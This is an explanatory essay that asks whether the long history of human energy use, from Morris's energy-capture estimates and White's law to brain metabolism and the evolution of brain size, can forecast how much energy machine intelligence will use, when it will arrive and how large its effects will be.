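# Energy use, intelligence and precedent: can the history of energy tell us anything about machine intelligence?

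## What does the energy analogy claim, and what does the reply say?

The energy analogy is a loose group of arguments that compare intelligence with energy use and extend the comparison to machine intelligence, meaning AI systems that do work that requires thought in people. Brains use a lot of energy for their size, and over the long run, societies with more technology have used more energy than societies with less. Some writers use one or both of these facts to predict how much energy machine intelligence will need, when it will arrive or how large its effects will be. Others reply that nothing like machine intelligence has existed before, so no past trend applies to it.

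The comparison appears in very different kinds of writing. In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* (2022), the historian Ian Morris argues that prosperity of every sort comes down to energy. The investor Marc Andreessen goes much further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he wants to put intelligence and energy in a "positive feedback loop" and drive both to infinity. Anders Sandberg, who writes about the long-term future of technology, asks a more open question in *Energetics of the brain and AI*: what can we learn about human and machine intelligence from energy needs, and about energy needs from intelligence?

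### Units

Power is the rate at which something uses energy. Physicists measure energy in joules and power in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. Electricity bills use the kilowatt-hour, the energy that a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour, which is 3.6 million joules. Nutritionists use the kilocalorie, which is about 4,184 joules. The "Calorie" on a food packet is a kilocalorie, a thousand times larger than the physicist's calorie, as the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2014) points out in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*.

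Morris puts the least that a person can live on at roughly 2,000 kilocalories a day. To turn that into watts, convert to joules and divide by the number of seconds in a day:

- 2,000 kilocalories × 4,184 joules = about 8.37 million joules
- 8.37 million joules ÷ 86,400 seconds = about 97 watts

So a person runs on about 97 watts, roughly the power of a bright incandescent bulb. *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026) repeats the usual figure of 20 watts for the brain, which is about a fifth of the total. Oxygen measurements give much the same share. According to *Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy use, a resting adult consumes about 250 millilitres of oxygen a minute and the brain takes 49 of them, though it makes up only 2% of the body's weight.

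These are round numbers, and other writers choose different ones. Chaisson calculates 130 watts for the whole body from the average diet today, about 2,800 kilocalories a day, which makes the brain's 20 watts about 15% of the total. The neuroscientists Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, put the brain at 12 watts.

For whole societies, it matters whether an energy figure is a total or an average per person, because the two can change at different rates. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). That averages about 19 trillion watts over the year, or some 2,300 watts for each of a little over eight billion people, which is about 24 times what a person needs as food. Sandberg, in *Energy requirements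 of the singularity*, notes that the world's total has kept rising while use per person has stayed roughly level since the 1970s.

The 600 exajoules are primary energy, which is energy as found in nature, in coal, oil, sunlight or falling water, before conversion losses. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* puts the loss at roughly two-thirds of the energy in fossil fuels. At that rate, a data centre that draws one kilowatt-hour of electricity from a coal plant accounts for about three kilowatt-hours of energy in coal. Comparing a country's primary energy with a computer's electricity use therefore requires adjusting for these losses.

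A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. FLOP measure an amount of computing, as joules measure energy, and FLOP per second measure its rate, as watts measure power. According to Stiefel and Coggan's figures, the supercomputer Frontier used 21 million watts to perform 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 80 billion FLOP per joule.

AI systems use computation, and therefore energy, at two stages. Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model each time somebody asks it a question. A developer can add up the total energy used to train a given model once training ends, while inference keeps using energy for as long as people use the model. The brain's 20 watts is the power it uses while running, so its closest counterpart is inference. The counterpart of training is much less clear. Candidates include childhood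 and the whole of evolution.

### Three arguments that people run together

Forecasters commonly use the past to predict the future in two ways. One is extrapolation, which means extending a trend beyond the data on the assumption that whatever produced it will continue. *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on the physics blog Do the Math, deliberately does this to an absurd length. It assumes that the world's energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or tenfold every century, and acknowledges from the start that its assumptions are "deeply flawed". The other way is to pick a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to supply a base rate for it. For example, someone might estimate how long a kitchen renovation will take by asking the neighbours how long theirs took.

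The energy analogy uses both methods in three separate arguments, about demand, timing and size.

The demand argument concludes that machine intelligence will use a great deal more energy. In its historical form it goes like this:

1. Over the long run, societies with more technology have used more energy.
2. They used more because the things their technology let them do took energy to do.
3. Machine intelligence is a further advance of the same sort.
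4. So a society with machine intelligence will use much more energy than a society without it.

Both modern statistics and long-run measures such as Morris's energy capture support the first premise. Energy capture counts all the energy people take from their surroundings as food, fuel and materials, per person per day, and it has risen, with interruptions, for thousands of years. Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* reports that world energy use has grown sixfold and the world economy fourteenfold since the Statistical Review first appeared three-quarters of a century ago. Energy use grew more slowly than the economy, so energy intensity, the energy used per unit of economic output, fell by more than half.

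"More energy" in the conclusion can mean a larger total or a larger amount per person. Chaisson adds a third possibility, the energy that flows through each gram of a system each second. He treats this as a measure of complexity for stars, animals, societies and machines. Sandberg points out that a machine could score extremely high on Chaisson's measure and still use little energy in total if it were light enough.

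Stiefel and Coggan reach a demand conclusion without the history. They start from the brain and assume that equal intelligence takes an equal amount of computation, however cleverly somebody writes the program. Then they multiply four quantities to get the power that a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, would draw:

- the power of one brain, 12 watts
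- the factor by which computers are less efficient than brains, which they put at 2.7 × 10^13 on the basis of a detailed simulation of mouse brain tissue
- the number of brains the machine has to outdo, 8 billion, since people think in groups
- the margin by which it has to outdo them, 3, from the difference in brain size between people and chimpanzees

The product is about 7.8 × 10^24 watts. Even a machine that had to outdo only one brain would need about 10^15 watts by this calculation, while the generating capacity of the whole United States is 1.2 × 10^12 watts. Stiefel and Coggan conclude that superintelligence is highly unlikely on present kinds of hardware.

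Other people accept that AI will need enormous amounts of energy, but conclude that somebody should supply that energy, not that the machines won't come. When SpaceX bought the AI company xAI in 2026, Elon Musk called a million satellites working as data centres a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *SpaceX Acquires xAI to Enable Solar-Powered, Space-Based AI*. The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by the total power they use, and a civilisation at the second level uses the full output of a star.

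The timing argument concerns dates:

1. The human brain achieves its intelligence with a certain quantity of some resource.
2. Once engineers have about that quantity of the resource, they will be able to build a machine that matches the brain.
3. A trend shows when they will have it.
4. So machines will match the brain at around that date.

The quantity in the first premise is a biological anchor, a number taken from brains or evolution to estimate what human-level AI will require. The third premise is an extrapolation. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this way in 1988. He estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and strong AI to follow, by about 2010. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a critical dialogue about such forecasts, Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "argument from comparable resource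 consumption".

The resource can vary. Moravec used the computation needed to run a mind, measured in operations per second. Others have used the computation needed to create one, adding up all the operations that evolution went through before it produced the human brain; Yudkowsky recalls one such total of around 10^43. The resource could in principle also be power, and the anchor would then be 20 watts. Yudkowsky uses this example to attack the whole pattern of argument.

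The size argument is about how much machine intelligence will change:

1. The great jumps in energy use came with transformed societies.
2. The size of the jump in energy is a fair guide to the size of the transformation.
3. Machine intelligence will bring another jump, at least as large.
4. So it will transform society at least as much as the earlier jumps did.

The standard case is the industrial revolution. An article on energy and industry at VoxEU explains that before it, economies got most of their energy from plants, which capture less than 0.5% of the energy in the sunlight that reaches them, and that muscles fed on plants did most of the mechanical work. Coal removed the limit that plant growth had set on the energy supply.

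Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, comes close to the size argument but doesn't derive AI's effect from its energy use. He charts six long-run measures, including energy capture, life expectancy and income per person. All six bend sharply upwards soon after 1800, and he finds no other change in recorded history of remotely similar size. He then compares possible future developments with that change. A universal cure for cancer would add less than three years to American life expectancy, and he expects AI that could automate most human labour to have a vastly greater effect. He assumes that the industrial revolution caused the changes that followed it, a view he calls "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove".

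The three arguments can be combined. The conclusion of the demand argument, a big rise in energy use, can serve as the third premise of the size argument, and the timing argument then adds a date. Andreessen combines the first two in his manifesto, where he argues that more intelligence and more energy feed each other and produce abundance for everybody.

Still, each conclusion could hold without the others. Sandberg considers a technological singularity, a hypothetical period in which technology advances extremely fast, probably driven by AI. He accepts that advanced thinking might need very little energy. In that case, society would change enormously, but people who believed the demand argument would have been misled. Companies might instead build vast data centres for AI systems that change society little. We could also correctly predict when human-level AI will arrive without knowing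 what it will cost to run or what people will do with it.

### Two meanings of "this has never happened before"

People who reject the energy analogy often answer that machine intelligence has no precedent. That sentence can support two quite different conclusions.

One conclusion is that a trend lasts only as long as its causes do, so past trends are not a reliable guide if machine intelligence changes those causes. Yudkowsky makes this point against the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who forecast human-level computing for the 2020s and then extended the same smooth curve of improving computers for decades beyond it. Yudkowsky objects that human researchers produced that curve, and that there is no reason for it to continue unchanged once machines that think much faster than people are doing the research. Muehlhauser quotes Nick Beckstead making a similar point about catastrophes, that past experience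 gives little reason for confidence that progress would continue after a disaster worse than any before.

The other conclusion is that something without precedent is unlikely. Human history is long, and people have predicted many upheavals over the course of it. The argument is roughly that if a kind of upheaval has never occurred in all that time, it is probably rare or impossible, so anyone who forecasts one for the next few decades should expect to be wrong.

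These two conclusions have opposite effects on a forecast. Anyone who thinks old trends no longer apply has lost a guide to the future and should consider a wider range of possibilities. Machine intelligence might need far more or far less energy than the trend suggests, and might arrive earlier or later. The claim that the unprecedented is unlikely relies heavily on the past, because the long absence of such an event is evidence only if the future resembles the record. Accepting that claim narrows the range towards things going on much as before. It also gives a reason to keep trusting the old energy trend, since nothing is expected to break it.

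A critic of the analogy might conclude both that the energy record is no guide to machine intelligence and that machine intelligence probably won't amount to much, because history contains nothing like it. Yudkowsky shows that a person can accept the first conclusion and reject the second. He thinks that past trends are nearly useless for dating human-level AI, but that its eventual arrival is one of the few predictable facts about the future, whether or not it is novel, because human brains prove that the problem has a solution. A critic who holds both conclusions has to explain which parts of the past are still evidence and why the energy record isn't among them.

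## How has energy use changed as societies grew more advanced?

The demand argument starts from the historical claim that societies with more technology have used more energy. Statistics can test that claim for about the last two centuries. For earlier periods, historians have to reconstruct energy use from houses, wages, bones and shipwrecks. The longest such reconstruction is Morris's energy-capture series.

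### Sixteen thousand years of energy capture

The series runs from foragers at the end of the last Ice Age to the United States in 2000. These are some of the estimates for the West, with the watts worked out in the same way as for food:

| Date | Leading Western region | Kilocalories per person per day | Watts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | Foragers in south-west Asia | 4,000 | 190 |
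| 5000 BCE | Early farmers in south-west Asia | 8,000 | 390 |
| 3000 BCE | First states, Mesopotamia and Egypt | 12,000 | 580 |
| 1300 BCE | Late Bronze Age kingdoms | 21,500 | 1,040 |
| 1000 BCE | The same area after its collapse | 20,000 | 970 |
| 100 CE | Roman Italy | 31,000 | 1,500 |
| 700 CE | Egypt, Syria and Iraq | 25,000 | 1,210 |
| 1700 CE | North-west Europe | 32,000 | 1,550 |
| 1800 CE | North-west Europe | 38,000 | 1,840 |
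| 1900 CE | North Atlantic economies | 92,000 | 4,460 |
| 2000 CE | United States | 230,000 | 11,140 |

In this table, Morris's figures for "the West" follow whichever Western region was most developed at the time, so they don't describe one people getting steadily richer. Some of the rise between 1900 and 2000 may come from ending the series with the United States, an unusually heavy user. In his parallel series for the East, Japan reached only 104,000 kilocalories per person in 2000, less than half the American figure, though it was hardly a less advanced country.

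Energy use per person has risen more than fiftyfold in total. The first doubling took about 9,000 years, while in the 20th century alone it grew by a factor of two and a half. In between, it sometimes fell for long periods. After Rome's peak, energy capture in the West dropped by about a fifth and didn't clearly recover until the 17th century. Farming societies seem to have reached a limit at around 30,000 kilocalories. By 1700, Europeans had printing presses, telescopes and ocean-going fleets, but by these estimates they used only about 3% more energy per person than Roman Italians had.

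Morris estimated energy use in earlier societies, such as Rome, by working backwards from the periods with the best evidence to those with the worst. For 2000 he had food and energy statistics. For 1900 and 1800 he added estimates of the wood and other plant matter that peasants burned and built with but seldom recorded. He splits the 38,000 kilocalories of 1800 into about 7,000 from fossil fuels, 6,000 from food and animal feed and 25,000 from other plant matter. Counting only coal would miss most of this and make the rise in energy use during the industrial revolution look much steeper.

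Different methods give very different estimates for Rome. Roman wages, converted into the wheat they could buy, come to about 25,000 kilocalories a day, though the results vary hugely. Estimates from the empire's economic output come to about 10,700 per working day, but they allow little for firewood and building materials. Morris relied most on archaeology: the size of houses, the number of shipwrecks, lead pollution from metalworking, and a single dump in Rome with the remains of 25 million pots. He settled on 31,000. Vaclav Smil, a historian of energy, thought that modern Americans use thirty to fifty times as much energy as Romans did, which would put the Romans at only 4,600 to 7,700. Morris objects that this would place Rome among the simplest farming societies on record, and that it fits poorly with Smil's own figures for 18th-century Europe. These objections seem right, but when two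 specialists differ by a factor of four or more, Morris's margin of 20% either way for systematic errors looks optimistic.

The earliest figure is firmer than most of those that follow it. Foragers can't live for long on less than about 2,000 kilocalories of food a day, and the remains of their huts, hearths and belongings suggest they used roughly as much energy again in other forms. The next reasonably secure figure is for about 500 BCE. Morris estimated the figures for the 13,500 years in between by comparing excavated settlements and judging how much more energy the later ones had taken to build and supply. He concedes that some of the steps are guesses, but when he tested halving the rise in the last thousand years BCE and doubling the growth of the Middle Ages, the overall shape of the curve hardly changed.

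The geoscientist Earl Cook had published a similar set of figures in 1971. Morris complains that Cook gave no sources, but Morris's own numbers consistently came out close to Cook's. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Morris used Cook's figures as his starting points. He changed them where they conflicted with the archaeological evidence, for example cutting Cook's 12,000 kilocalories for the farmers of 5000 BCE to 8,000.

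The way Morris estimates energy use is a worse problem for the demand argument than the size of the errors. For most of the series, he infers energy use from how large people's houses were, how many goods they owned and how far they traded. People also use these signs to judge whether a society is advanced. The early part of the curve therefore isn't independent evidence that advanced societies use more energy, because the method partly assumes that they do. The problem mostly goes away after 1800, when there are records of how much coal people burned.

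The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow called attempts to measure ancient incomes "a bit silly", and the economic historian Gregory Clark holds that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person in 100,000 BCE. Morris replies to Clark with Thomas Malthus's distinction between food and manufactured goods. Extra food led to more children, who ate it, while people kept their extra pots, tools and rooms. Evidence from skeletons partly supports this. People in Columbus's day were typically no better fed or healthier than people in 4000 BCE, although Morris estimates that their prosperity in manufactured goods had roughly tripled. So even if Morris is right, thousands of years of rising energy capture gave people more goods but did not make them healthier.

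### World energy since 1800

The record for the world as a whole is shorter. Our World in Data's *Energy Production and Consumption* (2020) combines Smil's historical estimates, which start in 1800, with the Energy Institute's modern statistics, switching between them at 1965 (notes to Our World in Data's *Energy mix*). Until the middle of the 19th century, most of the world's energy came from burning wood, crop waste and charcoal, and then coal use grew rapidly (Our World in Data, *How have the world's energy sources changed over the last two centuries?*).

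GlobeChart's *Energy Sources Through History* puts the rise in world energy use since 1800 at about thirtyfold, from roughly 20 exajoules a year to 600. Over the same period the world's population grew about eightfold, from around one billion to a little over eight billion, so energy use per person rose a bit less than fourfold. Population growth therefore accounts for more of the increase than higher use per person does, and a chart of the world total makes the link between technology and energy look stronger than it is.

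Societies have generally added new fuels to the old ones. Coal's share of total energy use peaked at about 60% around 1910 and oil's at 46% in 1973, but people kept burning more of both. In 2025, the Energy Institute found that every source of energy was at a record high, including fossil fuels.

World energy use has risen in nearly every year for more than half a century. According to Our World in Data, the exceptions were the early 1980s, 2009 after the financial crisis, and 2020 during the pandemic. Growth seems to be slowing, to between 1% and 2% a year. People in the heaviest-using countries consume as much as 100 times more energy than people in some of the poorest. The true gap might be even wider, but this is uncertain because the poorest households rely on firewood and crop waste, which few statisticians measure.

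These figures are much more reliable than any for Rome, but they still depend on choices about what to count. For commercial fuels, the Encyclopédie de l'énergie finds that adding up what the world consumes usually gives a total 3% to 5% lower than adding up what it produces. How statisticians count electricity made without burning fuel has a larger effect. Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts*, explain that the Energy Institute used to count 100 units of solar electricity as 250 units of primary energy, the amount of fossil fuel a power station would have needed to generate the same electricity. It now counts them as 100. Under either method, 100 units of electricity from coal count as about 300. A country that replaces coal power with solar power will therefore show a large fall in primary energy under the new method, even if it uses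 as much electricity as before.

### Two theories that make energy the measure

In 1943 the American anthropologist Leslie White proposed that energy drives cultural development, a claim now known as White's law. In his 1949 version, quoted in *Xenology* (Freitas, 1979), culture evolves when people harness more energy per person each year, or when the instruments they use to put that energy to work become more efficient. White used "culture" to mean everything the human species does and makes. He pictured it as three layers, with technology at the bottom, social systems in the middle and philosophy at the top, and he thought each layer largely determined the ones above it.

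Wikipedia's *White's law* gives the formula as C = E × T, where:

- C is the degree of cultural development
- E is the energy used per person per year
- T is the efficiency of the tools that use it

The law opens with the condition "other factors remaining constant". With T fixed, more energy means more development, and with E fixed, better tools do the same. In real history both change at once, so applying the law requires measuring both. Suppose one society uses 10,000 watts per person and turns 10% of it into useful work, while another uses 5,000 watts per person and turns 20% into useful work. Both get 1,000 watts of useful work per person, so they are equally developed by White's formula.

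Under White's law, a society can keep developing while its energy use stays flat or even falls, as long as efficiency improves fast enough. The law therefore doesn't imply that energy use will rise as societies advance. To draw the demand argument from it, one needs a further premise, such as that efficiency is close to its physical limits, or that people use more energy services when those services become cheaper.

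White's law may not be a discovery, because he measured how evolved a society was by the energy it could capture. By that measure, development rises with energy by definition, and no historical record could show otherwise. We can test the law against history only if we measure development in another way, such as by health, knowledge or what people can build.

The Kardashev scale leaves efficiency out. Nikolai Kardashev, a Soviet astrophysicist, proposed it in 1964 to classify civilisations on other planets, some of which might be millions of years older than ours. In the description by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *2060*, a Type 1 civilisation can use all the energy within reach on its planet, a Type 2 civilisation the output of its star, and a Type 3 civilisation the output of its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later turned the three types into a continuous scale:

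K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

Here P is the civilisation's total power in watts. Type 1 comes out at 10^16 watts, Type 2 at 10^26 and Type 3 at 10^36. For humanity, at a round 20 trillion watts:

- log10 of 2 × 10^13 = about 13.30
- 13.30 − 6 = 7.30
- 7.30 ÷ 10 = 0.73

Zhang and colleagues give humanity a score of 0.7276, which corresponds to about 19 trillion watts. The scale is logarithmic, so each step of 0.1 is a tenfold increase in power, and Type 1 is 500 times what humanity uses now. By the same formula, the world of 1800 scores about 0.58, so the score has risen by 0.15 over the industrial era.

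Because P is a total, K can also rise for reasons that few people would call progress. If the world's population doubled and everyone lived as they do today, K would rise by 0.03. If engineers found a way to do everything we now do with half the energy, K would fall by 0.03. In White's formula, the same gain in efficiency would leave E × T unchanged if people did the same things as before, and would double it if they kept using as much energy as before.

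### When use per person stopped rising

The United States is the clearest case of a rich country in which energy use per person stopped rising. *The Gee-Whiz Energy Graph* (Schroeder, 2022) shows that Americans used about 4,000 watts per person from all sources, including firewood, through most of the 19th century. Use then rose in spurts from 1897 to 1973, with a deep dip in the Great Depression, and peaked at about 12,000 watts in 1979. By 2022 it had gradually fallen to about 10,000.

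Both flat stretches count against a simple rule that energy use per person rises as societies advance. During the first, Americans built railways, telegraph lines and steel mills, but energy use per person barely changed. A likely reason is that they were replacing firewood, which they burned wastefully in open fireplaces, with coal and better stoves and engines. During the second, they adopted the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone.

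Our World in Data finds that total energy use is now falling in many other rich countries too, even where the population isn't. People usually offer four explanations, some better than others.

Higher prices may help explain why American energy use per person stopped rising, since the rise ended with the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979. In the Energy Institute's 2026 review, the think tank Ember writes that the shocks of the 1970s permanently changed the course of world oil demand. Econbrowser's *Energy demand and GDP* (2014) uses a later episode to show how prices could have such an effect. It assumes that oil use rises by 0.7% for each 1% of growth in the world economy, which implies that the world should have been using about 13 million barrels a day more in 2013 than it was, a shortfall of about 16%. If a 1% rise in price cuts use by 0.25% in the long run, the price would have had to rise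 from $60 a barrel to about $116 to produce that shortfall, and $116 was close to the actual price. However, both percentages are assumptions, and the calculation covers only oil. Prices also can't fully explain the American change, because oil was cheap again from the mid-1980s until the early 2000s and energy use per person never returned to its 1979 peak.

Our World in Data attributes the falls in energy use in richer countries to efficiency, and large efficiency gains have been physically possible. For example, an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol one, according to Ember's figures in the Energy Institute's review. The effects of efficiency and prices are hard to separate, because expensive fuel is one of the main reasons people buy more efficient cars and furnaces.

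Energy use per person has levelled off in rich countries probably partly because people there have enough. A family can only heat so many rooms and drive so many miles. But the amount that counts as enough seems to vary between countries, since Japan used less than half as much energy per person as the United States in 2000. Any limit must depend on how people build their cities and what they are used to.

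**Manufacturing moved abroad.** National statistics count the fuel burned inside a country. When an American factory closes and Americans buy the same goods from China, American energy use falls and Chinese energy use rises. This surely explains part of the fall in some countries. It can't explain Sandberg's observation that world energy use per person has been roughly level since the 1970s, because the world total includes factories wherever they are. That world average combines falling use in many rich countries with rising use in poorer ones, so it isn't evidence that everybody has stopped wanting more energy.

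The long fall in energy intensity also holds up against the objection about factories. Over three-quarters of a century, the world economy grew fourteenfold, or about 3.6% a year, while energy use grew sixfold, or about 2.4% a year. The energy used per unit of output therefore fell by about 1.1% a year, partly because machines improved and partly because economies shifted towards services, which use less energy than steelmaking. Total energy use still rose because the economy grew faster than intensity fell. But the energy used to produce a given amount of prosperity has changed over time, so past figures can't simply be applied to the future.

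### Hall's case that the levelling-off was a failure

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist and futurist, looks at the same American record and thinks something went wrong. In his book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, he describes a trend of about 7% annual growth in usable energy going back 300 years to the first steam engines. He calls it the Henry Adams curve, after the historian who noticed in the early 1900s that the world's coal power kept doubling. Hall attributes three percentage points of this growth to population, two to greater efficiency and two to more energy per person. Energy per person stopped growing in the United States in the 1970s. Hall blames this for a marked slowdown in the technologies that make a big difference to people's productivity, health and travel, and he wants the country to get back on the curve. Robin Hanson, an economist who reviewed the book on his blog Overcoming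 Bias, says he has heard this thesis from engineers many times and agrees with it.

Continuing to improve efficiency at the same pace as before the 1970s can't make up for the loss of growth in Americans' energy use. In Hall's breakdown, efficiency was already improving by 2% a year before then. In White's terms, E × T used to grow by about 4% a year per person, so once E stopped growing, T would have had to improve twice as fast to maintain that rate.

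The 2% figure is questionable. Schroeder found that Hall's smooth curve is an exponential with a constant 2,500 watts added, which the chart hides by starting its vertical axis at 2,000 watts. Hall defends the addition by arguing that firewood shouldn't count as energy. With all sources included, American energy use per person grew by an average of 1.4% a year from 1897 to 1973, and by less over any longer period. It tripled in those 76 years and was more or less flat before and after, rather than growing steadily for 300 years.

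The comparison should use useful work per person, which a chart of primary energy per person doesn't show. Hall has reason to discount firewood that sends most of its heat up the chimney, and to care more about the energy that drives machines. But we then have to discount wasted energy in 1979 as well as in 1879, and the big American cars and badly insulated houses of the 1970s wasted a great deal.

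Energy use per person in the United States did break from its earlier trend in the 1970s, and Schroeder also calls the break striking. If it had kept growing by 2% a year from its 1979 peak, Americans would have been using about 28,000 watts each by 2022, nearly three times what they actually used. The chart is equally consistent with two explanations. The end of growth in energy use may have held back technologies such as flying cars, or progress in energy-hungry technologies such as aircraft may have slowed for other reasons, leaving people with fewer uses for the energy.

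## Was it greater intelligence that raised energy use?

Our ancestors' brains about tripled in size over roughly two million years, and bigger brains use more energy. But brains had stopped growing long before the rise in energy use that Morris describes. He estimates that energy use per person in the West rose more than fiftyfold over the last sixteen thousand years. People who compare intelligence with energy use often assume that more of the first led to more of the second, and the two increases can look like evidence for this if one ignores their timing.

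### What a brain costs to run

In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, Herculano-Houzel (2011) found that glucose use per neuron didn't rise with brain size across six species (mouse, rat, squirrel, macaque, baboon and human). Biologists used to assume that bigger brains have bigger neurons, each of which uses more energy. She calculated glucose use per neuron by multiplying published measurements of glucose use per gram of brain in awake animals by brain mass, then dividing by the number of neurons. The result varied by a factor of only 1.4 across the six species, although humans have about 1,200 times as many neurons as mice.

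The average comes to about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons. For a human brain:

- 86 billion neurons × 6 kilocalories per billion = 516 kilocalories a day
- 516 × 4,184 joules ÷ 86,400 seconds = about 25 watts

This is slightly more than the usual figure of 20 watts. On this account, the human brain uses such a large share of the body's energy simply because it has so many neurons.

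Six species is a small sample, and the average hides big differences between neurons in the same brain. A neuron in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, uses roughly 17 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, at the back of the head. Brains that use the same amount of energy can also be built quite differently. According to Herculano-Houzel, an owl monkey and a capybara each have about 1.5 billion neurons and a brain that uses 9 kilocalories a day, but the monkey has over 40% more neurons in its cortex.

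### How our ancestors paid for it

In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that the energy for a larger brain came from having a smaller gut, an idea known as the expensive-tissue hypothesis. Aiello's *Brains and guts in human evolution* gives the numbers for a 65-kilogram man. His brain is 850 grams heavier than they would expect in a primate of his size, and his gut is 781 grams lighter. A kilogram of gut uses about as much energy as a kilogram of brain, so the smaller gut offsets nearly all the extra energy the larger brain uses. Muscle uses so little energy at rest that, to get the same effect, he would have had to replace 19 kilograms of it with tissue that used none. Aiello and Wheeler also found that among 18 primate species, those with relatively large brains tended to have relatively small guts.

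The pattern did not hold up in a larger sample. *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler, 2011) compared 100 mammal species, including 23 primates, and corrected for body fat, which adds weight but uses little energy. Large-brained species didn't tend to have smaller guts, or a smaller version of any other organ that uses a lot of energy. Jack Baker, a researcher quoted in Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*, objected that the hypothesis is about human origins and that the sample contained no humans. That seems fair, and Isler and van Schaik later accepted part of it. *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* rejects the hypothesis as a general rule for mammals but allows that it may still explain the difference between people and great apes. It also mentions an experiment in which guppies bred for large brains ended up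 with smaller guts and fewer offspring.

Aiello and Wheeler had reasoned that something must have shrunk because people seemed to have the resting metabolism of an average mammal of their size. Newer measurements make this doubtful. Researchers give people and apes water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen, then work out how much energy the body uses from how quickly each leaves it. Herman Pontzer and colleagues used this method, as *The Homo erectus Female Revisited* recounts, and found that after allowing for body size and activity, humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans. At Herculano-Houzel's rate, a human brain uses 336 kilocalories a day more than an orangutan's, so the 820 extra kilocalories would supply that more than twice over.

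In *Metabolic scaling, energy allocation tradeoffs, and the evolution of humans' unique metabolism*, Yegian, Heymsfield and colleagues (2024) compared people with mammals in general. They divided energy use by the amount predicted for an average mammal of the same size and body fat in the same climate, so a typical mammal scores 1. Chimpanzees in zoos and sanctuaries scored 0.96 overall, with high resting energy use (1.48) and very low energy use for activity (0.49). Thirty Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, scored 1.42 overall, with high energy use both at rest (1.64) and for activity (1.24). Captive chimpanzees may be less active than wild ones, but even 50% more activity would raise their activity score only to 0.74. The Hadza resting figure is weaker evidence because it was calculated from an equation, not measured.

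Americans scored 1.20 overall, lower than the Hadza, so nearly all of the historical rise in energy use has gone into things outside the body.

Cooking might have helped to pay for the brain by getting more energy out of each hour of eating. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel, in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, used the feeding times of 11 primate species, from marmosets to gorillas, to estimate how many hours a primate would need to spend eating raw food. Their model sets energy eaten equal to energy used:

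H × 25.352 × M^0.526 = 70 × M^0.75 + 6 × N

Here H is the hours spent feeding each day, M is body mass in kilograms and N is the number of neurons in billions. For a 70-kilogram person:

- the body needs 70 × 70^0.75 = about 1,694 kilocalories a day
- the brain needs 6 × 86 = 516 kilocalories
- an hour of feeding supplies 25.352 × 70^0.526 = about 237 kilocalories
- 2,210 ÷ 237 = about 9.3 hours a day

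Gorillas feed for nearly eight hours a day on average, and sometimes for ten, so an ape's raw diet seems barely able to support a human brain. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that *Homo erectus*, with an estimated 62 billion neurons, probably overcame this energy limit by cooking its food.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that our ancestors found food no faster than an ape of the same weight would. Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (2016). Their equation implies that a 70-kilogram person with 100 billion neurons, even with a more active body, would need to forage for only about six hours a day if they got 500 kilocalories an hour, for example by eating more meat and fat. They also fed mice raw or roasted beef for four days and found that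 roasting did not increase the energy the mice got from it.

The dates are a further problem for cooking. According to *Burn Selection*, a 2026 paper on fire and human evolution, early *Homo erectus* 1.8 million years ago already had a brain nearly twice the size of a chimpanzee's. The oldest reasonably good traces of fire are about a million years old, and Cornélio and colleagues accept clear evidence of human control only from about 790,000 years ago. The lack of older traces is only weak evidence that there was no earlier fire, though. In 2025 archaeologists reported heated clay, cracked flint axes and two pieces of iron pyrite from a single field in Suffolk. According to the University of Liverpool's *Research shows humans making fire 350,000 years earlier than thought* (2025), this moved the earliest known fire-making from 50,000 to over 400,000 years ago. On current evidence, cooking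 may have supported the later growth of the brain, but it probably didn't start it.

### Paying for a brain is different from producing one

These hypotheses all explain how our ancestors got enough energy to support a large brain, but none shows that extra energy makes an animal more intelligent. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel's figures for gorillas provide a counterexample. A gorilla eats for nearly eight hours a day and takes in about 335 kilocalories an hour, or about 2,600 kilocalories a day, which is more than their model requires for a person. Yet it has about 33 billion neurons, well under half the human number, because most of the energy goes into its large body.

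Aiello distinguishes between a "prime releaser", which removes a limit on brain growth, and a "prime mover", which makes larger brains worth having. A better diet may have been the releaser, and something else, such as life in larger groups, the mover. Isler and van Schaik similarly ask why most animals haven't become smarter, since most would surely benefit. They answer that few could supply the extra energy a larger brain needs. They list several ways to do so, including a steadier food supply, slower reproduction and help with raising the young. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* estimates that the brain's glucose use peaks in childhood, at about two-thirds of the energy the body uses at rest.

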